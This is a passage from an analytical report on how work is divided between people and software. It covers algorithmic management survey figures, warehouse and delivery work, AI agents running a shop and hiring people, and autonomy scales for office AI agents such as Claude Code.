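De Micheli and colleagues report from the same survey that algorithmic management affects 42.3% of EU workers, from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark. This is hard to reconcile with Eurofound's figures for three practices among employees, which add up to 47%. A total of 42.3% would mean that very few people experience more than one of these practices, but task allocation and performance monitoring are both most common among clerical workers, technicians and machine operators, which suggests considerable overlap. The 42.3% probably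 includes other practices or weaker answers, so it is not a reliable measure of the share of workers whom software directs.

### Which workers software directs

The Joint Research Centre found that direction was related to the kind of device workers carry. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues counted how many of eight forms of algorithmic management each person experienced, including the four in the table above plus automatic rankings and automatic rewards. The average was 0.95 overall and 1.62 among people who used only mobile devices, such as a picker with a handheld scanner.

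People who used a computer, a mobile device and AI tools averaged 0.87, the same as people who used a computer and a mobile device without AI. The survey covered AI tools that people use knowingly, mainly chatbots, so the result again shows that this kind of use has little to do with being directed by software.

Software also directs workers outside warehouses. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found high levels of such direction among train drivers and physiotherapy assistants, though they sampled only 49 drivers and 44 assistants. In either job, a wrong instruction could injure someone, so being able to refuse it matters more than it does for a warehouse picker given a route. The interviewers didn't ask whether workers could refuse. An automated instruction to a train driver might be a rota change or a speed limit, which have very different consequences.

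Algorithmic management is already normal in some sectors. *Computer in command* (2024) reports on a survey of more than 6,000 trade union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland by the European policy foundation FEPS and several Nordic think tanks. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76% experienced at least one form of algorithmic management, and they reported less autonomy, heavier workloads and more stress. The figure includes monitoring, and it can't be extended to the whole workforce because it describes union members in selected sectors.

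People who find work through online platforms are also closely controlled. In a survey by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, three-quarters of online platform workers reported constant time tracking, though the survey used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit. Eurofound cites a 2025 survey in which only 3% of workers earned most of their income through platforms and another 2% earned part of it that way.

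### Links with working conditions

Across all EU workers, the links between direction by software and working conditions are weak. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues report correlations of −0.04 with autonomy and +0.03 with stress, each accounting for less than 0.2% of the variation. These are simple correlations, not adjusted for differences between sectors or countries.

Conditions are clearly worse than average for the roughly 7% of workers who are directed by software and also have their physical location tracked digitally. Many of them work in mining, transport and logistics. They report more stress and less autonomy and flexibility. The combination may matter because instructions are much harder to ignore when the employer can see, for example, that a picker has left the route.

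Eurofound also finds that employees subject to algorithmic management reported higher demands and more job strain, which it defines as demands that exceed the resources a job provides. The link with strain was strongest for automated scheduling and performance monitoring, and weakest for automated task allocation. Having software choose the next task may therefore be less of a burden in itself than unpredictable hours or constant measurement. As with the 2019 results, though, the jobs may have been demanding before employers introduced the software.

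Task allocation was the practice most closely linked to changes in the job. Employees whose tasks were assigned by a program were more likely to say that technology had created new tasks for them and removed others. This fits Dekker and Woods's view that automation changes the job.

### Comparing the stages

The 2019 survey asked only about instructions, but the Joint Research Centre's figures allow a partial comparison between stages. At the information acquisition stage, employers digitally monitor the working hours of 37% of EU workers and record the comings and goings of 36%. Automatic allocation of tasks, a form of decision selection, affects 21%, and compulsory instructions affect 10%. Software therefore collects information about more workers than it makes decisions for, as the four-stage model would lead a designer to expect.

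These are stages of the manager's job, though. Tracking a picker's hours gives the manager information but doesn't help the picker find an item. None of the surveys measures all four stages of the picker's own work, as the table shows.

| Survey | What it asked | What it found | What it cannot show about the four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiWaBe 2.0, in Arntz and colleagues | Whether AI regularly assigns employees' tasks, sets their hours or evaluates them | 3.3%, 2.5% and 0.9% of German employees | Decisions by software that employees don't regard as AI, and who carries out the tasks |
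| OECD employer survey | Whether the manager's firm has any of 15 tools to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers | Instruction tools in 69% of firms in four European countries, about 90% in the US and 25% in Japan | The level of automation at any stage, and how many workers must follow the tools |
| Joint Research Centre, in Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | Whether a device allocates hours or tasks, sets the pace or gives instructions that workers have to follow | 24%, 21%, 5% and 10% of EU workers | Whether software or a manager made the decision, and how much of the action machines do |
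| European Working Conditions Survey, in Eurofound | Whether a computer program monitors performance, allocates tasks or determines hours | 19%, 18% and 10% of EU employees | Whether employees can refuse the program's decisions, and who carries them out |

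## Workplaces where software directs manual work

Roughly 10% of EU workers have to follow automated instructions from a device. Surveys can't show what those instructions leave workers to decide, or what happens when an instruction is wrong, so those details have to come from particular workplaces. Warehouses and delivery platforms routinely use software to direct people. In 2026, a shop, a café and an online marketplace also let AI agents assign physical tasks to people. An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one.

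### Picking by voice

Some food retailers' warehouses use a voice system similar to the handheld device that shows one shelf at a time. *Quand l'ouvrier devient robot* ("When the worker becomes a robot"), a study based on fieldwork in these warehouses, describes workers who wear headphones and a microphone. A digital voice gives them each task, and they confirm each action by saying a keyword that the software recognises.

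The software selects each task using its record of what the customer ordered and where the goods should be, along with the keywords it recognizes from the worker. The worker walks, lifts and stacks. The software cannot detect a burst carton, and the worker can presumably report one only by using a keyword, if the system has one for it, or by finding a supervisor.

Workers who described the job compared themselves to robots that could not act outside the script. In the study's fieldwork, this comparison proved unsatisfactory because the instructions cover only which item comes next. The worker still decides how to grip a sack of potatoes and what to put underneath it.

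In *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, a literature review for Eurofound, Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk (2025) observe that established procedures and direct supervision make resistance in ordinary workplaces visible and easy to punish. A picker who stops confirming tasks may also leave a record of exactly when they stopped. Managers usually decide whether to change an instruction, since software in these workplaces mostly supports them rather than replacing them.

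### Robots that bring the shelf to the picker

Voice-directed pickers walk to the goods. In the other common arrangement, conveyors and mobile robots bring bins or whole shelves to a picker who stays in one place. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (2022) calls this goods-to-person. The picker still takes out each item by hand and adds it to the order, but machines do the carrying, so the picker no longer has even a route to think about.

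Amazon's warehouses have attracted the most research. *Lucy and the chocolate factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2024) uses annual injury records from 141 of them between 2016 and 2020 to compare sites with and without robots. Amazon and a coalition of unions, both interested parties, have made their own comparisons. Amazon's figures appear in the trade publication Retail Brew (2023), and the labour-law blog OnLabor quotes the coalition.

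| Comparison | Period | Result at robotic sites |
|---|---|---|
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016 to 2020 | Severe injuries 40% lower, non-severe injuries 77% higher |
| Amazon, in Retail Brew | 2022 | All recordable incidents 15% lower, incidents with time off work 18% lower |
| Union coalition, in OnLabor | 2019 | Serious injuries more than 54% higher, at 7.9 per 100 workers |

Some of the conflict comes from how each source defines a serious injury. Burtch and colleagues call an injury severe only if the worker misses work, so a sprain that puts someone on light duty is non-severe. The coalition appears to count light-duty cases as serious. Sprains and strains, which Burtch and colleagues also found increasing, could therefore account for most of the coalition's higher rate.

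Amazon's figures are consistent with the academic study on injuries that cause time off, but they are hard to reconcile with a 77% rise in other injuries. Unless incidents with time off made up more than five-sixths of all incidents at the non-robotic sites, the remaining incidents must have been less common at robotic sites too. Amazon's figures cover a later year than the study, and newer equipment may have reduced injuries. Amazon and the coalition both appear to have compared simple rates, which may also reflect differences in the size, age or stock of the warehouses. The academic study deserves more weight because it used several years of records and its researchers had no stake in the result.

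The paper's two percentages don't show whether robots reduced injuries overall. Total injuries fall only if severe injuries make up more than about 66% of injuries at a comparable traditional site.

Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in minor injuries at least partly to a faster pace. The rise was especially sharp in busy periods such as the winter holidays. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025). People at robotic sites described the work as "not physically exhausting" and better than at older sites, but they also reported higher targets, in some cases two to three times as many picks. Some workers burned out and others "zoned out", which matters if the employer relies on them to notice a wrong item.

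A pick rate can double without anyone's hands moving faster. If walking takes up 60% of a picker's shift, removing it allows 2.5 times as many picks at the same handling speed, but the picker's wrists and shoulders then make 2.5 times as many movements an hour. Automating one part of the physical work can therefore make the rest more harmful, even if nobody tries to speed it up.

A well-designed handover between robot and person can reduce that harm. Retail Brew reports that Amazon said its Sequoia system would spare pickers from regularly reaching above their heads or squatting. Strains and similar disorders made up 55% of Amazon's recordable injuries in its 2022 safety report.

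### Delivery and driving by app

On ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms, software assigns, monitors and coordinates the work in real time with little human involvement. In food delivery, a matching program uses incoming orders and the locations of couriers' phones to choose a courier, and may also set the price. The courier collects the food, rides to the address and finds the right door.

*Reframing Automation* (Gilbert, 2023), a working paper from the UK's Institute for the Future of Work, uses the term "low discretion" augmentation for technology that reduces the judgement and skill a job requires. It gives the example of route instructions for taxi drivers. A driver who follows the app no longer needs detailed knowledge of the city.

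Couriers have more formal freedom than voice-directed pickers because they can reject an order. Riso and colleagues list strategic rejection among the ways platform workers game the software, along with faking their GPS location and informally redistributing shifts. However, Gilbert describes systems that score workers' performance and use the scores to reward them with hours, pay or status, or to punish them by withdrawing hours or ending the contract. A courier who refuses a delivery may therefore get less work later.

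Workers can also find it hard to reach anyone who can change the instruction, whereas in ordinary workplaces a picker can at least go to the supervisor. Gilbert points out that workers with less access to managers are less able to challenge a decision.

Being able to refuse an instruction matters more in courier work than in warehouse picking because a bad instruction can cause a road accident. Gilbert cites research suggesting that workers take safety risks when their contracts depend on speed. The advice from levels-of-automation research would require platforms to let couriers turn down unsafe routes or delivery times. A platform that lets couriers reject orders but gives less work to those who do meets this requirement formally but not in practice.

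Gilbert cites a survey of gig workers in which 54% were anxious about having less say over how they do their job, and 53% about it becoming harder to use their skills. These figures reflect worries about the future, so they don't measure how much autonomy the workers have already lost.

### A shop with an AI manager

In service work, software may schedule shifts by itself or suggest a rota for a manager to approve. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI agent has had the manager's job since April 2026. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, gave the agent $100,000, a credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit.

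The agent, called Luna, is built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, it runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. It chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, the agent writes that it makes dozens of decisions every day, including staff schedules, mostly without human input. It refers problems it can't solve to "the Board". The post is the agent's own account rather than a log of who made each decision.

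Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the company's agent-run businesses have no human "decision-makers", although staff do the physical tasks that the AI can't do itself.

SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and got an employee to come in at the last minute. Later, in June, two hospital researchers visited while Luna was offline, and the employee on duty lacked the authority to take their money. The researchers spent about two weeks arranging to buy two mugs by email, and the mugs arrived broken. Better situation awareness would not have helped, because the employee already knew what was happening.

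Staff were better able to correct the software at a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm. An AI agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account, which also describes a "Hall of Shame" shelf where baristas displayed Mona's odd purchases.

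In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed one of the San Francisco workers, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company as believing this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee, and a worker at the shop confirmed the dismissal to Pirate Wires. But Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote months earlier, and it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

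On the ten-level scale, this is roughly level 4, a suggestion that people can reject. It also fits the models' guidelines, because losing a job is serious and a person had plenty of time to decide.

Andon Market is a demonstration that Andon Labs calls a controlled experiment. The company employs the staff itself, guarantees their pay, and did not expect the store to make much money. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reported a loss of around $13,000 at one point and a lease of $7,500 a month. An ordinary retailer would have to cover such losses, and would also need to know how much unpaid work the staff and owners were doing to correct the AI agent's mistakes.

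Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop became more successful after they gave the agent newer models, revised instructions and better tools, so its early mistakes are a poor guide to what later agents will do.

### Agents that hire strangers

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists early tasks such as collecting a package from a post office and, for $100, holding up a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign". The article describes the site as probably a gimmick.

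Far more people than agents signed up to RentAHuman, a site where AI agents hire people for real-world tasks. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reports the site's own early figures of more than 81,000 registered workers and around 80 active agents. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, has since advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

The number of tasks is a better measure of activity. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) counted 303 publicly visible, active listings on 20 February, when the home page gave a total of 12,049. The home page total is probably higher because a single listing can offer places to many workers.

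*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited listings from 31 May. Nearly all came from RentAHuman, and two rival marketplaces were nearly empty. After advertisements and other unsuitable posts were removed, 779 tasks remained. The platforms' labels identified the customer as human for 676 of them and as an agent or bot for 72, with the other 31 unclear. People therefore appear to have posted about 87% of the tasks, even though RentAHuman is publicised as a place where AI hires people.

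Even the 72 are uncertain, because they came from just 20 displayed names and the labels don't show who designed or supervised a task. Customers had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings. The audit covered only what the listings requested, so it can't show how many people did the work or got paid.

The listings show how a software customer checks physical work. Nearly half (48.5%) required action in the physical world, and 37.1% asked for a photo as proof. The worker therefore gathers information as well as doing the task. Among listings with an agent or bot label, 75.0% required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55.3% of those with a human label. YeckehZaare treats this difference as a hypothesis because the comparison was chosen after seeing the data.

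### Machines that do the physical work

In other workplaces, the machine does the manual work and a person monitors it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Machines Can’t Do (Yet) in Real Work Settings* draws on 30 older case studies, including one of a farm machine that tells weeds from lettuces and cuts the weeds down. A helper walks behind it, watches for faults and can call on remote experts. Cutting down a lettuce by mistake does little harm, so letting the machine decide is consistent with the models' advice. But the helper has the kind of monitoring job that Fitts and colleagues distrusted in 1951.

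In another case, a manager at a hamburger restaurant judged that a robot called Flippy was good at frying but not at flipping burgers, and did not use it for flipping. This is close to applying the Fitts list, since the manager compared the robot with the staff one task at a time.

For *How Digital Technologies Modify The Work Characteristics* (2021), Fréour, Pohl and Battistelli interviewed people in an organisation that was introducing drones and robotic process automation (software that carries out routine computer tasks). Employees' autonomy did not fall when the technology took over repetitive, unmotivating tasks. Niehaus and colleagues cite the study for an increase in autonomy, which is a stronger result. The interviews covered only one organisation, so they show that this outcome is possible but not how common it is.

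Refslund studied public-sector workers in Denmark and found that new technology improved their physical work environment but challenged their autonomy.

The table gives rough grades for the main cases on the four-stage model.

| Work | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Decision selection | Action implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-directed picking | High | Full | Full | None |
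| Picking from shelves that robots bring | High | Full | Full | Medium: robots carry, people grasp |
| Food delivery by app | High | Full | High: couriers can reject an order | None |
| Shifts at Andon Market | High | Full | High: Andon Labs can step in | None |
| A task that an agent posts on RentAHuman | Low: the worker sends the evidence | High | High: workers choose whether to apply | None |
| Robotic weeding | High: a helper watches for faults | Full | Full | High |

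The first five rows fit the pattern Niehaus and colleagues described, in which software does much of the deciding and people do much or all of the physical work. The rows differ in how easily the worker can say no to the software, but the grades mostly don't show this.

### Why software decides and people carry out the work

Picking accounts for up to 55% of a warehouse's operating costs, according to *Dynamic AGV Task Allocation in Intelligent Warehouses* (2023), so owners have a strong reason to automate as much of it as they can. Even so, they have made much more progress in automating the choice of which item to pick than in automating the grasping.

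The best-documented reason people still do this work is that machines have difficulty handling varied objects. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that computers can match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they can match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Warehouse robots also gained the easier ability first. *Design and Development of an automated Robotic Pick & Stow System* (2017) describes moving goods around as a problem that mobile robots had solved, while picking items from shelves with a person's accuracy and dexterity was still far too hard.

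Robots have improved since then. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) report in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* that Amazon's Robin robots picked up to 6 million packages a day from unsorted piles, though packages are probably easier to grasp than the loose contents of a shelf. Komando (2026) explains in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* that robotics companies were still paying people to film their chores in September 2026, because robots can't learn hand movements from the internet.

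Cost is hard to separate from difficulty, since a warehouse has no use for a robot that can handle everything but is too expensive. Amazon's fleet of more than 750,000 mobile robots suggests that a large employer will pay for machines once they work well enough. Delivery platforms have less reason to, because they would have to pay for the robots, whereas couriers supply their own bicycles and cars.

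People may also get whatever tasks are left over. Gilbert uses the term "pre-automation" for automating as much of a job as possible, including its judgements, until technology can replace the worker completely. Leftover tasks can also add to a worker's load, as when checkout assistants have to staff the tills and help customers with the self-service machines. This explains why the remaining job may be badly designed, but not why physical tasks are the ones left over, which depends on the cost or difficulty of automating them.

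None of these explanations accounts for why the instructions are compulsory. A warehouse that can't buy a good robot hand could still let pickers change the order of their stops. Gilbert reports that some developers openly aim to reduce workers' discretion, which leaves less room for error and lets employers hire less experienced people. Some suppliers advertise reductions in "non-productive time". Such claims are only indirect evidence of employers' motives, because they reflect what suppliers think employers want.

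Different observations would support each explanation:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Software is cheaper than robots | Employers with similar goods buy picking robots sooner where wages are higher |
| Handling varied objects is hard | Robots take over uniform packages but not mixed goods, even at employers that can easily afford them |
| People get the leftovers | The human job changes whenever a machine improves, and nobody plans what remains |
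| Employers want control over pace | Instructions stay compulsory where optional ones produce the same output |

An employer could test the last row most directly by using the same routing program at many warehouses and choosing at random which ones let pickers depart from the route. If output and errors were the same in both groups but managers still required pickers to follow the route, efficiency would not explain their choice. If output fell where pickers had the choice, it would be hard to tell whether managers required the route to control pace or for ordinary efficiency.

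The difficulty and cost of automation plausibly explain why, for now, people still handle the goods. Employers' wish to control the pace of work, or to spend less on skilled workers and training, better explains why those people often can't depart from the software's instructions.

Levels-of-automation models seem to have had little influence on these choices. Amazon justifies its robots on safety grounds, and Andon Labs runs its shop to find out how agents fail. The clearest cases of organisations trying the models are still the airlines and the oil-drilling group that Jamieson and Skraaning described, and neither got much use from them. But employers rarely publish how they divided up a picker's job, so a designer may have consulted one of the scales without outsiders knowing.

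## Office work with AI assistants and agents

People do the lifting in warehouses because robots still handle mixed goods poorly. Office work rarely has that obstacle because carrying out a decision often means changing text or code, which software can do. Much office AI therefore divides the work differently from compulsory picking. A person sets the goal, the AI works out the steps and carries them out, and the person approves or reviews what it did.

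The most detailed records of this arrangement cover programming, and most come from Anthropic, an AI company. It sells Claude Code, an agent that reads and edits a project's files and runs commands. Anthropic is therefore describing its own product, and Axios pointed out in *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary. The records are still worth using because few outsiders can see what people ask an agent to do.

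### One software change under three arrangements

Suppose a programmer has to add a button to a warehouse's picking app so that pickers can report an empty shelf. Information acquisition here means finding and reading the relevant code, and information analysis means working out what the button would affect. Decision selection means choosing a design and the files to change. Action implementation means editing the files, running the tests and releasing the new version to the pickers' devices.

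With suggestions only, the AI proposes a few lines of code at a time and the programmer decides whether to use them. With approval of each step, an agent proposes an edit or a command and carries it out once the programmer agrees. With review after completion, the agent makes and tests the whole change in a separate copy of the code, and the programmer decides whether to release it. The grades below are rough.

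| Arrangement | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Decision selection | Action implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Approval of each step | High | High | Medium | High |
| Review after completion | High | High | High, except for the release | High |

On the ten-level scale, suggestions are at level 4 and approval of each step is at level 5. With review after completion, the edits and the release are at different levels. Each edit is at level 7 or 8, because the agent makes it first and the programmer can read about it later. The release is at level 5, because nothing reaches the pickers until the programmer approves it.

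This does no harm if the programmer can throw the copy away. But an agent may also do things along the way that nobody can undo, such as emailing a supplier or deleting live customer records. The programmer would then be reviewing decisions that had already taken effect.

The older models fit these arrangements better than they fit compulsory picking. For example, an arrangement in which a person approves each step is close to decision support, level 5 of Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy.

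### Delegated and collaborative use

Anthropic (2026) uses a model to sort conversations into five types for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Two count as automation. In a directive conversation, the person hands over a task, such as translating a document. In a feedback loop, the person asks for a piece of work and then for changes, such as making an email more casual. The other three (task iteration, learning and validation) count as augmentation, in which the person stays more involved.

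On Claude's chat service, augmented and automated use are close to equal. Anthropic classed 52% of conversations from November 2025 as augmented and 45% as automated. In the previous report, automation was slightly ahead, at about 49% to 47%. By February 2026 the augmented share was 53%, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The changes are small, and Anthropic had changed the product in the meantime, for example by letting Claude create files. The figures don't support the idea that people steadily hand over more as they get used to AI, at least in chat.

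The shares are also a poor measure of how many decisions people give up. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) separately rated Claude's autonomy from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translating a document is the report's own example of a directive request, yet translations scored among the lowest because the original text largely determines the answer. Websites and games scored high because they involve many choices. A translator who delegates everything may therefore hand over fewer decisions than a web designer who discusses every page with the AI.

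Autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

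More capable models explain only part of this difference. Among sessions that used the same mid-range model, Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. That may be right, but the gap may also reflect who chooses each product, since someone who wants to delegate a blog post without supervising the work has a reason to pick the one designed for long tasks.

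In *Working with AI* (Tomlinson et al., 2025), Microsoft researchers labelled 200,000 conversations with the company's Bing Copilot assistant twice, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the AI did. If someone asks how to print a document, for example, the user is trying to operate office equipment and the AI is teaching them to use it, but the user still does the printing. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap at all. The conversations date from 2024, when agents that could print the document themselves were much less common.

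### Who makes the decisions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

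"Execution" here includes choosing a file or a command, which the four-stage model counts as decision selection rather than action implementation, so both percentages belong to the decision selection stage. Claude carries out nearly all the actions, whoever chose them. The study therefore shows that people keep most of the broad choices and leave most of the detailed ones to Claude. In the warehouse example, the programmer decides that pickers need a button, and Claude decides where the code for it goes and how the app sends the report.

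A detailed choice can matter more than a broad one. Suppose Claude stores each report of an empty shelf under the picker's name. Managers could then see who reports the most problems, which the programmer may not have intended. In the percentages, that choice counts the same as the choice of a file name.

A typical session had about four turns, each made up of a message from the user and Claude's work in response. A typical message led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per message. Even when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per message. Those users presumably gave detailed instructions in advance, since they didn't send a message before every action.

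Claude took more actions per message for people who knew more about the task, from about five for novices to 12 for experts. A session counted as a verified success if there was solid evidence, such as code that passed its tests. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

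These results fit the advice that whoever supervises automation needs the skill to judge it, but they may exaggerate the effect of expertise. The model rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify, so someone who tells Claude to run the tests will look more expert and will also leave better evidence of success. The researchers compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value and month, but that doesn't remove the overlap between the measures of expertise and success.

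The study covers only interactive sessions. Anthropic says that use in which no person exchanges messages with the agent makes up a substantial share of activity. Users therefore probably make a smaller share of decisions across all Claude Code work than these averages suggest.

### Execution before judgement at Anthropic

Anthropic's engineers delegate more of their work to AI than most of its customers do. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company stated that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. From July to September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing Claude's work and less writing code line by line.

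Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution. The prospectus also doesn't specify how much of Claude's code went into use without human changes. The two figures are hard to reconcile. If the volume of code per engineer were 45 times the 2024 average and engineers wrote 10% of it, each would be writing 4.5 times the entire 2024 average by hand. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for them to write no more than that average. Either Claude's share of the volume is well above 90%, or Anthropic counts contributions in some other way, such as by the number of changes.

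At Anthropic, automation of execution has clearly gone further than automation of the final judgement, which has become harder because there is 45 times as much code per engineer to judge. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, identify human attention as the bottleneck. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

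Employees responded by building tools that show what the agents are doing and by monitoring groups of agents instead of individual steps. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", and it is the kind of new work Dekker and Woods predicted. Anthropic's hiring managers also now emphasise autonomy and judgement more and technical knowledge less, though a reviewer without technical knowledge may have trouble exercising that judgement.

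### How much involvement workers want

Usage records show what people do with the tools they have, which may not be what they would choose. In the Stanford study *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 workers how much human involvement they wanted in their own tasks, and asked 52 AI experts how much the technology required. Together the ratings covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations.

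Both groups used the Human Agency Scale, whose five levels are roughly as follows:

- H1: the AI does the whole task by itself.
- H2: the AI needs a person's input at a few points.
- H3: the person and the AI work as equal partners.
- H4: the AI needs substantial input from a person to do the task well.
- H5: the task depends on a person throughout.

Higher numbers mean that the person does more, the reverse of the older scales. Workers were positive about automating roughly 46% of the tasks. But H3 was the most commonly preferred level in 47 of the 104 occupations, and workers generally wanted more involvement than the experts considered necessary.

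H3, or equal partnership, doesn't specify how people and AI divide the work. It could describe a programmer who makes every decision and types nothing, or one who does half of the deciding and half of the typing. These programmers would have very different jobs and different chances of noticing a mistake. The experts' ratings also date from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Workers' preferences may last longer if they depend on which parts of the job people enjoy.

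Workers often don't get to choose how work is divided between them and the software. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 Americans who used AI or other decision software at work for *From Tool to Agent*. The six doctors received suggestions and made the final call themselves. The five bank employees did an office version of machine-directed work, in which automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans and the employees had to explain the outcome to customers.

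Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for this situation, in which workers answer for results that software has largely decided. Their interviews show that office workers don't always set the goal, but can't show how common the bank arrangement is, because the three fields studied (healthcare, finance and management) were chosen for contrast.

### Autonomy scales for AI agents

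Researchers have also written new scales for agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels, each named after the role it leaves to the user. The table matches each level with its nearest equivalent in the older schemes.

| User's role | What the agent does | Nearest older level |
|---|---|---|
| L1. Operator | Acts on the user's commands | Endsley and Kaber's level 3: the person decides and the computer implements |
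| L2. Collaborator | Plans and works jointly with the user, who can edit its work or take over at any time | Endsley and Kaber's levels 4 to 6, in part |
| L3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks the user for expertise and preferences | No close match |
| L4. Approver | Works alone unless it fails, faces a serious risk or needs permission | Level 5 of the ten-level scale for risky actions, level 7 or 8 for the rest |
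| L5. Observer | Plans and does everything, while the user can read logs and switch it off | Level 8 of the ten-level scale |

Like Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 list, the new scale runs along a single line from human to machine control and treats approval and monitoring as separate roles. L4 improves on the older list by letting the level depend on the action, so an agent can fix a spelling mistake without asking but has to ask before it deletes a database.

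Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale drops the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues used. An agent that researches suppliers alone and then buys only what its user tells it to could be at L1, because the user commands every purchase, or at L4, because the agent works alone until the purchase. Parasuraman and colleagues could grade the research and the purchase separately. Feng, McDonald and Zhang also replace the earlier predictions about the operator with open questions for designers, including how to prevent "meaningless approvals".

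Their five roles also have the same gap as the older scales, because the person is always the agent's user. There is no role for the bank employee who passes on a refusal or the stranger who collects a package for an agent. Lee and colleagues similarly object that, in autonomy frameworks generally, developers set the agent's autonomy and the human role follows from it, even though the person working with the agent may not have chosen that autonomy or benefit from it.

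Other scales measure different things under similar names. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one by Morris and colleagues in which the "consultant" is an AI that helps only when a person asks, whereas for Feng, McDonald and Zhang the consultant is the person, and the agent takes the initiative. Another scale in the compendium runs from "restricted autonomy", a single automated task, to performing all tasks without oversight, so it mixes the number of tasks an agent can do with how closely anyone supervises it.

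*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five user roles to help companies sort their agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. Autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk, since an L5 agent that tidies meeting notes can do less damage than an L4 agent that pays invoices.

Anthropic applies a scale from the research group Epoch AI to its own research and development. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI does large chunks of work under close direction, and at AL4 it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of Anthropic's research and development at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. At that pace, the Claude Code averages for October to April may already be out of date.

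### When approval becomes automatic

Having a person approve each of an agent's steps only partly fits the older advice, which favours low to moderate automation of both decisions and actions when the stakes are high. The agent waits for the person's decision but carries out the actions itself. Actions may be the safer part to automate. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier research in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* and concluded that automating information work or actions tends to cause fewer problems than automating decisions.

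In the earlier moving-boxes experiment, people recovered worse from a failure when they no longer carried out the actions themselves, even if they still made the choices. Someone who approves an agent's edits is in roughly that position. Anthropic's survey for its June 2026 report found that people who delegated more to AI reported learning at the same rate as everyone else, but Anthropic acknowledged that skills can erode without people noticing.

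Review after completion can be consistent with the advice, provided the agent cannot do serious harm before the review and the reviewer has the time and knowledge to reject the work. The empty-shelf button could easily meet both conditions. A change with thousands of lines could meet the first but fail the second, because the programmer may have no practical way to check it before the deadline.

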